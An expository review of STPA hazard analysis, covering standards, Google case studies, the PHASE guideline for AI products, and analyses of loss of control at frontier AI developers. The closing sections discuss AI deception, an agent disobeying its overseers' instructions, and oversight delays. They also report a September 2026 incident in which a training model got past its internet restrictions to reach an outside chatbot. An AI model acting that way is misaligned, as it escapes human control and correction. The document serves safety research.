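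The 2019 committee included device makers such as Medtronic and Philips, and staff from Massachusetts General Hospital and Kaiser Permanente. Most members had no obvious stake in STPA, so their reference to it is better evidence of outside acceptance than a standard from the SAE task force. However, one member, John Hatcliff, knew the method well and had worked on adapting it to connected devices in 2014.

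### Nuclear power and cybersecurity

MIT's list also includes documents from fields where a design flaw or an attacker can defeat several safeguards at once:

| Document | Subject | What it does with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry | Digital controls in nuclear plants | Apply it to these controls |
| NEI 20-07, a draft from the US nuclear industry's trade association | Single causes that disable several nuclear safety systems | Outlines a procedure |
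| NIST SP 800-160, volume 2, from the US standards institute | Systems that can withstand cyberattack | Permits it as a source of attack scenarios |
| RTCA DO-356A | Cybersecurity of aircraft | Includes the security version as a method |
| A code of practice from the IET, a British engineering institution | Safety and cybersecurity together | Recommends it |

Only the IET's code clearly recommends STPA. The length of MIT's full list makes the method look somewhat more established than it is, because the list mixes finished standards with drafts and research reports. It also includes ISO 26262 under "others", although Bongirwar (2021) points out in *Leveraging Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Efficient ISO 26262 Compliance* that even the 2018 edition permits STPA without naming it. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, does refer to STPA.

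### What regulators accept

No regulator appears to require STPA by law. Thomas and Young write that government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now require it, but they don't name any. Their claim is plausible for contracts, where a customer can ask for any analysis it wants.

The US Food and Drug Administration endorses ISO 14971 but doesn't make it compulsory. *Med-tech industry smart move* (McCarty, 2026) quotes an industry adviser who says following the standard is still the smoothest way to satisfy the agency's inspectors. Almost any alternative means more work for both the manufacturer and the agency. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to put its STPA results inside an ISO 14971 file. For connected devices, the DiMe Society, which promotes digital medicine, advises developers to thoroughly analyse the risks from hazards the connections create, and STPA could supply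 much of that analysis.

Vehicle authorities also focus on whether a manufacturer can make a convincing case for safety. UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, has had rules for automated lane keeping in force since January 2021. These include special requirements for functional and operational safety, an assessment form and track tests. For fully automated vehicles, the European Union has authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management system and judge whether its safety concept covers the relevant traffic situations, hazards and risks. An STPA can help a manufacturer show that its safety concept covers these, but the manufacturer still has to test the car.

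In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the national agency, NHTSA, has used STPA only in research. In its study of automated lane centring, it derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones as examples for engineers, which no company has to adopt. Similarly, in aviation, *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, explains STPA to safety experts who want to use it.

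### STPA in a standard for AI

At least one AI standard mentions STPA. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related functions of cars. It includes a five-page STAMP and STPA example in an annex marked "informative", meaning non-binding. The specification requires a safety analysis of the AI system but leaves the choice of method open. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, lists STPA among the usable techniques, along with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP.

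ISO left the search for vehicle hazards out of this specification, because engineers do that work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how the pieces fit together for a camera system that recognises stop signs:

1. Engineers analyse the whole vehicle and decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable.
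2. They work out how far from the sign the car must detect it to stop comfortably, allowing for speed and bad roads.
3. They turn this into a requirement for the learned component. It must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of camera frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
4. They add limits on false detections, since a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and on errors in the sign's position.
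5. The AI team then chooses training data, builds the component and tests it against these requirements.

STPA could contribute to the first of these steps by tracing what the rest of the car does when the camera misses a sign. It could not supply the 95% figure, but that figure doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Scattered misses leave the car many other chances to see a sign, but if a branch hides one sign completely, the car misses it in every frame, and the average over all signs may still be above 95%. An analyst who asks when the decision software would wrongly treat the road ahead as having no stop sign has a good chance of thinking of the branch.

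The annex may change, because by February 2026 ISO had marked the specification for revision.

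## From web services to machine learning, 2020 to 2026

Google tried STPA on its online services before SAE published its recommended practice for the method in 2022. Tim Falzone, a Google engineer, and John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, described the pilot in *STPA at Google* (2021). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and identified several defects. Finding these up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

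That estimate assumes the engineers would have found the same defects without knowing about the incidents, and that someone would have fixed them in time. Mylius quotes the claim without the reasoning behind it. Google could have tested the claim by withholding the incident reports from the analysts until they had finished their list, then asking outsiders to look for matches. The pilot is good evidence that STPA can produce useful findings about software with modest effort. The figure of four incidents is weaker because it is a judgement by people with a stake in the method.

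### A quota that shrank too far

Google's site reliability engineers keep services such as Maps and Cloud running. They usually work with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure. Developers can release new features as fast as they like until a service has used up its budget, and then they have to stop. This doesn't work for a privacy breach or permanent data loss, where the acceptable amount is zero. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, gives this as one reason for Google's interest in STPA.

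The main example is a program called the quota rightsizer. Each internal service at Google has a quota of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the rightsizer reduces the quota so that the spare capacity doesn't go to waste. The control action is "reduce quota", and it is unsafe when the new quota is smaller than what the service needs.

The analysts considered four ways this could happen. The rightsizer could have faulty logic, it could receive wrong feedback or none, its command could fail to arrive, or the quota system could respond wrongly to it. They soon focused on the feedback. Several data collectors and some complicated calculations produced the figure for a service's usage. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would give the service a smaller quota than it needed, even while working as designed.

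An outage in 2021 happened in this way:

1. The rightsizer received incorrect feedback about how much a critical service was using.
2. It calculated a new quota far below the service's actual use.
3. As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene.
4. Nobody received any notice that a reduction was pending.
5. The reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

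Engineers had paid much more attention to how the rightsizer adjusted quotas than to the information it relied on. Falzone and Sloss report the same imbalance in other Google systems. The example also shows why STPA analysts look for hazards as well as the events that set them off. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before anything went wrong, so a single alert to the right person could have prevented the outage.

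Falzone and Sloss do not say whether the analysts identified this scenario before or after the outage. If they identified it afterwards, they already knew where to look, and the example is mainly a good explanation of an outage. Falzone and Sloss do write that Google has since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. Each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time, and together they produced hundreds of scenarios "with a wide range of impacts". That description doesn't show how many could have caused a serious outage.

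### A road closure that never reached the map

In a second example, from Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the Google Maps engineer Theo Klein describes a planned program to keep road closures up to date. The program would read a file of current closures, compare it with the previous file and apply the differences to the map's database. Everyone who reviewed the design approved it.

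Klein then asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA. They started from a loss, which was that Maps sends drivers into a street closed for a parade. The unsafe control action was that the program does not add a closure when the road is closed. They found this scenario for it:

1. The second version of the file contains a new closure for the parade.
2. The program spots the difference from the first version and tries to add the closure, but the request to the database fails. The retries fail too.
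3. The third version arrives, with the parade still in it. The program compares it with the second version and finds no difference.
4. The program does nothing, and the closure never reaches the map.

In STPA's terms, the program has a wrong process model. It treats the previous file as a record of what is on the map, which is no longer true after a failed request. Comparing each new file with the map itself would avoid this flaw.

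The team found three flaws in the first session and asked for another. Five engineers eventually found seven flaws, spending a total of about 27 hours, including the time to fix them. The fixes were quick because they only had to rewrite a design document. This is better evidence than the rightsizer example, since reviewers had already passed the design and the team had no outage to guide them. But it is still one example, chosen by an engineer who calls himself a convert to STPA, and any second review tends to find something.

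In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, a 2025 conference talk, Klein goes further and claims that using STPA at the design stage has "prevented major incidents". As with the pilot's estimate, Klein can show that a flaw existed and that the team removed it, but not that it would otherwise have caused a major incident.

Google teams rarely complete an STPA. Klein says on the podcast that they usually stop after about 20%, because by then they have found so much to fix. His colleague Jeffrey Snover calls the MIT approach absolutist. It suits a nuclear plant, where the designers have to deal with every scenario, but Snover thinks commercial software needs something lighter. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways they can happen and, above all, by how much they would cost to prevent.

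Ranking by cost is sensible when a team has many outages to prevent and limited time, but it could leave the most serious flaw until last if that flaw is expensive to fix. Stopping early has a similar drawback, since the team learns nothing about the parts of the system it didn't analyse. An auditor using SAE's J3307 would probably mark such an analysis down, as Thomas and Young did with the government project that disappointed its sponsor. However, that project had no experienced facilitator, while Google's teams usually work with one.

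### Teaching it to other engineers

Finding enough of these facilitators has been difficult. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes several attempts to train more people, beginning with a class of 40 in 2021. The first courses relied on examples such as the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers found them interesting but didn't see how they applied to pure software, so the instructors added examples from Google's own systems.

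A two-day course on control structures came next. Its seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help. The hardest thing to teach was how much detail to leave out. A diagram of how data moves through a Google service can have far more boxes than anyone can reason about, while a typical control structure has 10 to 15. In one analysis, a four-box diagram was enough to show that one program lacked the information it needed to control another.

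Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half of those registered attended. Most attendees liked it but never tried STPA on their own systems. In response, Google started to build a self-paced version for engineers, with homework that amounts to the first part of a real analysis.

Google's engineers also teach STPA to outsiders. At MIT's 2026 workshop, Klein and Holthaus ran a practice session with Thomas, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), in which participants built a control structure for the engineers who respond to outages. Klein and Barroso offered another session, *STPA for Software Workshop*, for reliability engineers. On its own web page on the subject, Google is more cautious than its speakers and describes itself as "exploring" STAMP.

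### The argument for using STPA on AI

Falzone and Sloss write that AI is now central to almost every Google product, but their examples are still about outages. Other researchers were interested in the harm that AI systems do while running normally.

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued for STPA in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Koessler and Schuett did the same in a 2023 review of risk assessment techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries. The same year, in a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf proposed using STPA to study the safety properties that arise when parts of an AI system interact.

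Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, a paper they later revised, build on this work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A product rarely consists of an AI model alone. It combines the model with data, filters, other software and a user interface, and people in several teams or companies decide how.
2. These parts can cause harm together even if each has passed its own checks. For example, a classifier that meets a test of fairness may still do harm in combination with a bad dataset.
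3. Checking the model is therefore necessary but not enough.
4. A model can control other things or be under their control, even though its outputs are probabilistic. An analyst can therefore place it in a control structure.

The first three points support any method that covers the whole system, including FRAM, which examines how everyday variations combine. Only the fourth favours STPA in particular, and it is difficult to apply. An analyst can easily add the model to a diagram, but must then describe the representation of the world that the model's actions are based on. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they could see and control little of what their models had learned.

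Shalaleh Rismani and another group of colleagues had also interviewed AI practitioners about safety engineering, in a 2023 study that provides part of the practical case for STPA. Work on AI harms tended to be ad hoc, with different people in the same company identifying and handling harms separately. Practitioners particularly liked that STPA starts with the harms and helps them map a complicated system. Their interest suggests that companies might be willing to try STPA, but doesn't show that it would work for them.

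### Three systems and nine diagrams

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems that use different kinds of machine learning. They divided each into three stages, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, and drew a control structure for each stage. Rismani led the analyses using the STPA handbook and checked the results with specialists and against published research.

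The first system predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature infants. A Dutch hospital was developing it and running it in the background, so clinicians did not yet use its warnings. The early signs of sepsis resemble those of other conditions, and blood tests detect the infection only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and the antibiotics have side effects.

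In the diagram for use on the ward, the physician orders blood tests from the laboratory, diagnoses the infant and prescribes treatment. The warning system's position depends on the hospital's rules. If physicians may ignore an alarm, it is feedback, like a reading on a monitor. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system moves above the physician and the alarm becomes a control action. The software is the same in both cases, but an analyst using the second diagram is prompted to ask when an alarm would itself be dangerous.

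One unsafe control action is that the physician orders the blood test too late when the infant has sepsis. In one loss scenario, the system fails to raise an alarm, and the physician takes this to mean that the risk is low. A test of the model's accuracy would count the missed alarm but would not show that its absence made the physician less watchful.

The analysis also identified a hazard at the data stage that is just as useful to know about. The training data might include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the doctors' suspicions and score well in tests, yet be of little use on the ward, where it is meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything. Machine learning specialists call this kind of mistake label leakage, and a good reviewer might have caught it without STPA. The analysis adds a possible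 cause, that the people who chose the data had not consulted the physicians.

The second system is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin automatically. Researchers hope to use reinforcement learning to adapt the dose to each patient. In the control structure, the learning software sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and a glucose monitor sends readings back to the software. One of the 17 unsafe control actions is setting too large a dose. A faulty monitor could cause this, much as interference could in the earlier study of insulin pumps. A cause specific to reinforcement learning is a badly designed reward, for instance one that favours quick drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

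This diagram treats the monitor's measurement as a control action, although it would count as feedback under the handbook's definitions, as would the sensor readings in Sulaman's braking study. It also gives the patient nothing to control, even though the patient's food choices affect the glucose level that the software is meant to manage.

The analysts found one social or ethical problem in the design of the artificial pancreas and none in its operation. Clinical trials often leave out minorities and people with several illnesses, so standard doses may suit them badly. Personalised doses are meant to solve this, but if the developers train the software in a simulation that leaves out the same people, its doses may suit them badly too.

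The third case concerns text-to-image tools, which generate a picture from a written description. Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 participants, interviewed eight people, and drew on what artists and developers told them. The researchers analysed how a company prepares the training data, how it combines the model with filters, and how a filmmaker uses the finished tool to draw a storyboard for a client.

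At the data stage, a responsible-AI team tells a product team what the dataset must and must not contain. The product team then designs filters and decides how strict they should be. One unsafe control action is providing the requirements too late. In the matching loss scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews at once, so the product team goes ahead with outdated filters, and harmful images end up in the training data. Testing the finished model might well reveal the harmful images, but it would not reveal the cause.

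The lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each stage of this case and found 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. That is far less than the 200 to 250 hours that Hindmarsh and colleagues estimated for a radiotherapy clinic, but the diagrams are also much simpler. Rismani and colleagues report that the analysis identified some well-known hazards, such as sexual images of people who had not consented, and some that they believe are new, such as the possibility that filters built around English words might influence how language changes. Nobody has shown that the new hazards occur.

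### What PHASE changes

From these cases, Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. It keeps STPA's four steps and changes what analysts look for in each:

| Step | What PHASE adds |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Analysts consider poor performance and social harms as well as physical ones. They draw the system's boundary around a stage of development or use, not around the model. |
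| Control structure | The same component can be a controller in one setting and under control in another. Datasets, models and filters appear in the diagram. |
| Unsafe control actions | The four types stay the same. Common cases include malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams. |
| Loss scenarios | Analysts ask whether retraining, an update or a new use has changed what the model does, so that old safeguards no longer fit. |

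Several of these additions are changes of emphasis, since STPA already allowed for social losses and for teams as controllers. Rismani and colleagues state that in the text-to-image case they followed the original method and didn't alter it to find social risks. The results of that case are therefore evidence for ordinary STPA, and in PHASE they recorded what they learned from using it.

The last row of the table contains the most substantial addition. Older systems change too, and the Therac-25 became lethal partly because AECL had decided to remove the previous model's safeguards. But when reinforcement learning software keeps adjusting itself, or people find new uses for a general-purpose model, the system's behaviour can change without any such decision. The developers' process model then becomes outdated, and nobody has a particular reason to check it.

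Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE. First, analysts can find hazards that arise between components, a benefit the researchers acknowledge comes from STPA itself. Second, the analysis includes social causes and harms from the start. Third, a company can trace a harm to whoever could have prevented it. If the sepsis system contributes to a wrong diagnosis, for example, the cause might be missing data, poor training of the model or a physician's misunderstanding, and the company would trace each to a different team. Fourth, analysts can update the diagram as the system changes and look for new hazards.

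The cases illustrate the first three benefits well. The fourth is only a reasonable expectation so far, because none of the analyses followed a system through a change. The sepsis model was not yet in clinical use, and the insulin software was still at the research stage. Rismani and colleagues identified all four benefits by reflecting on their own work, so an outside team might value different things or find the guideline harder to use.

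Four people tested an early draft of PHASE, and students used the guideline in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems. Their feedback led to clearer wording. The paper reports no results on how many hazards the students found, how long they took or whether two students analysing the same system would have agreed. Agreement matters because Hulme and colleagues found weak to moderate consistency for STPA.

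### Losses that people disagree about

There is much less agreement about what an AI system should avoid than about the need to keep a radiation machine from killing patients. PHASE calls for analysts to include losses such as "loss of justice" and "loss of diversity". The guideline's running example is COMPAS, a program that American judges have used to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

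An invented example shows what happens when an analyst tries to turn "loss of justice" into a safety constraint. Suppose a program like COMPAS labels some defendants as high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 45 | 15 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 15 | 5 |

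In both groups, the high-risk label is right 75% of the time, and the program identifies 75% of those who reoffend. But of the people who do not reoffend, it wrongly labels 15 out of 40 in group A (37.5%) and only 5 out of 80 in group B (about 6%). As long as some high-risk labels are right, some are wrong and the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make all three figures equal across the groups.

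An analyst could write the constraint as "a high-risk label must be equally reliable for both groups" or as "people who will not reoffend must face the same risk of a wrong label in both groups". STPA provides no way to choose between them. Every later step depends on the choice, since a label that is safe under one constraint may be an unsafe control action under the other.

Losses can also conflict in ordinary STPA. A radiation machine must not deliver too much or too little, but the prescribed dose satisfies both constraints. An image filter may have no setting that avoids both losses. A strict filter blocks legitimate work by artists, and a lenient one lets harmful pictures through. The developers can improve the filter, but until it makes no mistakes, they still have to decide which kind of mistake they prefer.

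Rismani and colleagues don't claim to resolve such disagreements. They treat all potential harms from AI as valid subjects for analysis, and recommend looking for them in published lists of harms, in regulations and in discussions with the communities affected. Their main answer is that PHASE requires analysts to write down the losses first. This doesn't guarantee that analysts will be thorough, but it lets others see what was left out and object. Rismani and colleagues also suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

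This is a good reason to write the list down, but somebody still has to decide what goes on it. The guideline recommends four to six losses and allows no more than ten, so analysts can't include everything anyone considers a harm. Whoever runs the analysis usually has the most influence over the choice, and in a company, that is likely to be the developer.

The six losses in the text-to-image case are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, drawn from what artists, software engineers and responsible-AI staff said they valued. None of them covers the harm to a person shown in a sexual image without their consent, although the analysts name such images among the hazards they found. In their table, an unsafe image leads to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. A reader can spot this gap because the list is there to check, as Rismani and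 colleagues say. The analysts would probably have spotted it if they had also asked people who had been shown in such images.

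## Applying STPA to companies that build frontier AI

Rismani and colleagues analysed products that contain an AI model. Other researchers have applied STPA to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also use their own models internally, often as AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as code editors and databases. An agent that writes code may change the software its developer uses to train, test or monitor later models.

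The main worry is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system in time. In early work from 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a frontier developer. Two broader papers followed in December 2025 and June 2026. They share an author, Sean Fillingham, so they are not fully independent.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Developers usually test a model by itself, measuring what it can do and how it tends to behave, for example whether it cheats on a task when it has the chance. These tests don't cover the people and software around the model.

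Suppose, for example, that an agent writes 1,000 changes to a company's code each week, and tests show that 1% of its changes contain a dangerous flaw. Reviewers catch 90% of the 10 flawed changes, so one gets through. The company then triples its use of the agent without hiring more reviewers. The existing reviewers have to hurry and catch only 60% of the 30 flawed changes, so 12 get through. Twelve times as many dangerous flaws now enter the company's software each week, even though the model and its 1% test result haven't changed.

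In an STPA of the company, the reviewers and the managers who set their workload are controllers. The AI model is also a controller, because it controls the code, and engineers in turn control the model.

### Loss of control and the parts of a control loop

People use "loss of control" for different things, from a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system to a society that slowly comes to depend on machines it no longer understands. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to put these concerns into a common framework. STAMP treats every accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, so they described loss of control by where in the control loop the failure starts.

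Their loop is deliberately simple. A human controller oversees a process that contains an AI. Commands reach the process through an actuator, which here means whatever carries them out, such as a software update or a shutdown mechanism. Feedback comes back through a sensor, such as a monitoring system. The team went through the loop part by part and looked for ways that an advanced AI could make each one fail:

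| Part of the loop | Example of what can go wrong | Characteristic of AI behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm (how the controller decides) | The company knows it should switch the AI off but depends on it too much | High value of AI |
| Process model | Staff think the AI is less capable than it is, so their safeguards are too weak | Capabilities that testing did not reveal |
| Controlled process | The AI follows a command only when the command suits its own goals | Agency |
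| Actuator | A needed update waits for testing and approval | Software that takes time to change safely |
| Sensor | Feedback is wrong, incomplete or too fast for people to follow | Deception, speed |

Delays can arise anywhere in the loop. If the AI acts much faster than the people overseeing it, they may have to predict its actions instead of reacting to them, and their predictions may be poor.

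The full table has about two dozen entries, meant to help analysts look for causes in the fourth step of STPA. It is sorted in two ways. An engineer responsible for a particular system would start from the unsafe command and work back to the characteristic of AI that could explain it. A policymaker could start from a characteristic, such as dependence on AI, and see which failures it might lead to.

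Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat. One unsafe control action is that the human overseers don't take an inadequate agent out of service. One possible cause, found using the prompt about dependence, is that the overseers rely on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its mistakes.

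In a less obvious scenario, an agent disobeys for a good reason. The overseers tell it to flag every chat containing certain terms, but it has learned that other patterns are better signs of a plot, so it uses those instead. The overseers notice the missing flags and force it back to the original terms, which makes the system worse at finding bombs. In another scenario, the agent ignores a group's threats because it relies on misinformation that the group is harmless. The two cases look alike to the overseers, since in both the agent hasn't flagged what it was told to. To tell them apart, the overseers need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as reports of plots from other sources. The team's control structure includes such feedback.

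Many of the prompts restate concerns that AI safety researchers already had, such as a model that behaves well only during tests. The framework adds a connection between each concern and a particular command and part of the loop, where a designer might address it. Some entries are too vague to help much, such as one that gives the cause as a "misplaced control algorithm" and traces it to uncertainty about what AI can do. The team reports that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many prompts fitted the chat-monitoring case, but the team wrote both the prompts and the case.

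Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only one kind of control loop, and only while the system is in operation. They did not address systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, or systems with no single controller. They also left out managers and regulators, except as the source of the safety constraints. They did not compare their framework with one built on another method, and they consider it an open question whether it would work for AI far more capable than today's.

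These are large gaps for a frontier developer, because a model acquires its behaviour in training and managers decide when to train and release it. Self-improvement is also becoming a practical concern. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic, a leading developer, uses AI to speed up its model development significantly. Barrett and colleagues cite Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (2025), an essay on what AI developers can learn from safety-critical industries, as a demonstration that STPA can be used while an AI system is being built.

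### A developer reconstructed from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed a generic frontier developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They had no inside access, so they based their description of the company on the safety policies and reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on California and EU law. They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring of agents, human review of code and restrictions on what an agent can reach.

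They decided against estimating probabilities because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps that an analyst could put numbers on, and no catastrophic case has happened from which to work out a rate. They also rejected fault trees, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no single event that sets it off.

Alongside STPA, the team used a related method called STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis), which Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. STECA is for systems that exist only as a concept. The analyst takes a document describing how the system should operate and checks whether every control loop is complete and every duty is assigned to someone. AI developers don't publish such a document, so the team wrote one from the public sources. Where the sources left a duty unassigned, the team recorded the gap and did not fill it.

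The result was a table of 21 control relationships and about 50 points where something was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they are much thinner on who is in charge. Four duties had no named holder:

- Maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use.
- Assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires.
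- Pausing or restricting a model if the company loses confidence in it.
- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

The automatic safeguards have a similar gap. For example, the documents describe software that blocks a list of commands, but not who decides what belongs on the list or who checks whether it has become too permissive. Reviewers look at one code change at a time, so they could approve a series of small relaxations without noticing their combined effect.

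Carlucci and colleagues stress that someone inside a company may well hold each of these duties, but they found that outsiders can't tell. This matters most for the risk assessments and incident reports, because the law requires them. A real company could also have worse gaps than the generic one, which is credited with safeguards that only some developers have described.

One of their conclusions goes further than their table supports. They write that a named officer can expand a model's use by letting staff use it temporarily before a full audit, but that no named person has a matching power to reduce its use. In the table, however, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding whether to scale up. They are still right on the narrower point that the documents name nobody who can pause a model already in use. The table also lists no feedback for either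 of the officer's decisions, so an outsider cannot tell what information the officer would base them on.

### Three controllers and a late stop

For the STPA, the team reduced the company to three controllers, with its code as the controlled process:

| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an agent, replace its output with that of a more trusted model |
| Software engineer | Stop an agent, instruct it by chat, change its permissions |
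| AI coding agent | Write code, run commands on a computer |

The team listed six losses from the company's point of view. The two that matter most for loss of control are losing valuable information and losing human control over the company's code or infrastructure. The others include lost revenue and damage to reputation. None is a death or injury, because the team drew the boundary around the company and left harm to the public for a higher-level analysis. That keeps the analysis manageable, but a regulator who adopted the list unchanged would protect the public only from harm that also causes the company one of these losses.

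The seven control actions yielded 22 unsafe ones. Carlucci and colleagues highlight one in particular: the oversight team stops an agent too late, after it has already produced harmful output. They connect it to four general causes:

1. The team sees that it should act, but the company's procedure for deciding takes too long.
2. A warning exists but waits in a queue or gets lost on the way.
3. The warning arrives among so much routine data that nobody notices it.
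4. By the time the command arrives, other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output.

None of these requires a broken part or a model with bad intentions. Testing the model would not reveal them either, because they depend on how the company handles a warning. The public sources suggest the delay could be substantial. Where they give a figure, a person looks at a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends, and some sessions last for hours.

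One of the team's eight hazards is that the AI works faster than the company can detect and stop a problem. This describes a late stop almost exactly, yet the team traces the late stop to three other hazards. The matching safety constraint requires the delay in detecting and intervening to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity", which compares a length of time with a speed. To make the constraint usable, an engineer would have to work out how long the company has between an agent's first harmful action and damage the company can't undo.

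A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, the team verified them, and another copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types. The team treats the result as a list of candidates, which it did not rank because ranking would require records that only a developer has. It also acknowledges that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure.

They also applied FRAM and found that staff could gradually relax several safeguards at once under the same pressures, or upgrade a model without adjusting the monitoring to match. Over time, AI-written code could become the standard for judging new AI-written code, and the agent's explanation of its changes could sway reviewers.

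Carlucci and colleagues write that none of their findings would have come from studying the model alone. That is probably right, but studying the model alone is a weak baseline. An experienced auditor with the same documents might also have asked who has the authority to pause a model. The team did not test whether STPA finds more than an ordinary audit would.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

Five months after that paper, OpenAI published a figure for part of the delay. OpenAI can cut off a model's output to a research job within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The statement describes several layers of protection and a safety review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and from there to release.

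The system that does this is called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run, the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
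4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

The 35 seconds come from a cache, which temporarily stores recent answers so the system can handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request.

OpenAI put the mechanism in the engines because researchers write and often change the code for their own jobs. A stop therefore works even if that code is faulty. The Therac-25 likewise needed an interlock that did not depend on the program that might be wrong. Control Room also addresses a loss scenario from the June paper, in which a stop command works only if the program receiving it carries it out.

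The 35 seconds do not cover the causes of delay that the paper links to a late stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. A person or monitoring program must first notice the problem and decide to act. Stopping a job also doesn't undo what it has already done.

An incident in September 2026 shows how long the earlier stages can take. A research model in training at OpenAI got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the times:

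| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| A monitoring program raises an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| A person starts to review it | 3 minutes more |
| Someone stops the run by hand | About 2.5 hours more |

Detection worked reasonably well, but a long delay followed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically, and that when it didn't, people were confused about whether to stop it at all. An agent taking one step every five seconds would take 7 steps in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours. A faster switch makes little difference while people are still deciding whether to use it. It could help much more if the monitoring program sends the stop order itself, which Control Room allows.

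The incident is better evidence for STPA than most matches between an analysis and a later accident. The paper singled out the late stop three months before the incident, so the analysts did not write the scenario afterwards or bury it among hundreds of others. But many people would have thought of the danger of a late stop without STPA. And the paper dealt with agents that staff use for everyday coding, while the incident happened in training.

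The analysis also missed a more useful detail because its control structure puts the monitoring program and the human reviewer in one box, "safety and security oversight". If analysts drew them as separate controllers, they would have to ask what the reviewer concludes when the automatic stop doesn't happen. The reviewer might take its absence as a sign that the run is acceptable. The team's own STECA table separates the monitors, the human auditors and the people who respond to incidents, so the public documents contained enough information for a more detailed diagram.

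### Access to the real control structure

A control structure drawn from public documents shows how a company says it works. In the defibrillator study, Vernacchia and Wong had to correct a diagram based on the manual after asking what rescuers really do. Someone analysing an AI company would have to ask its staff similar questions.

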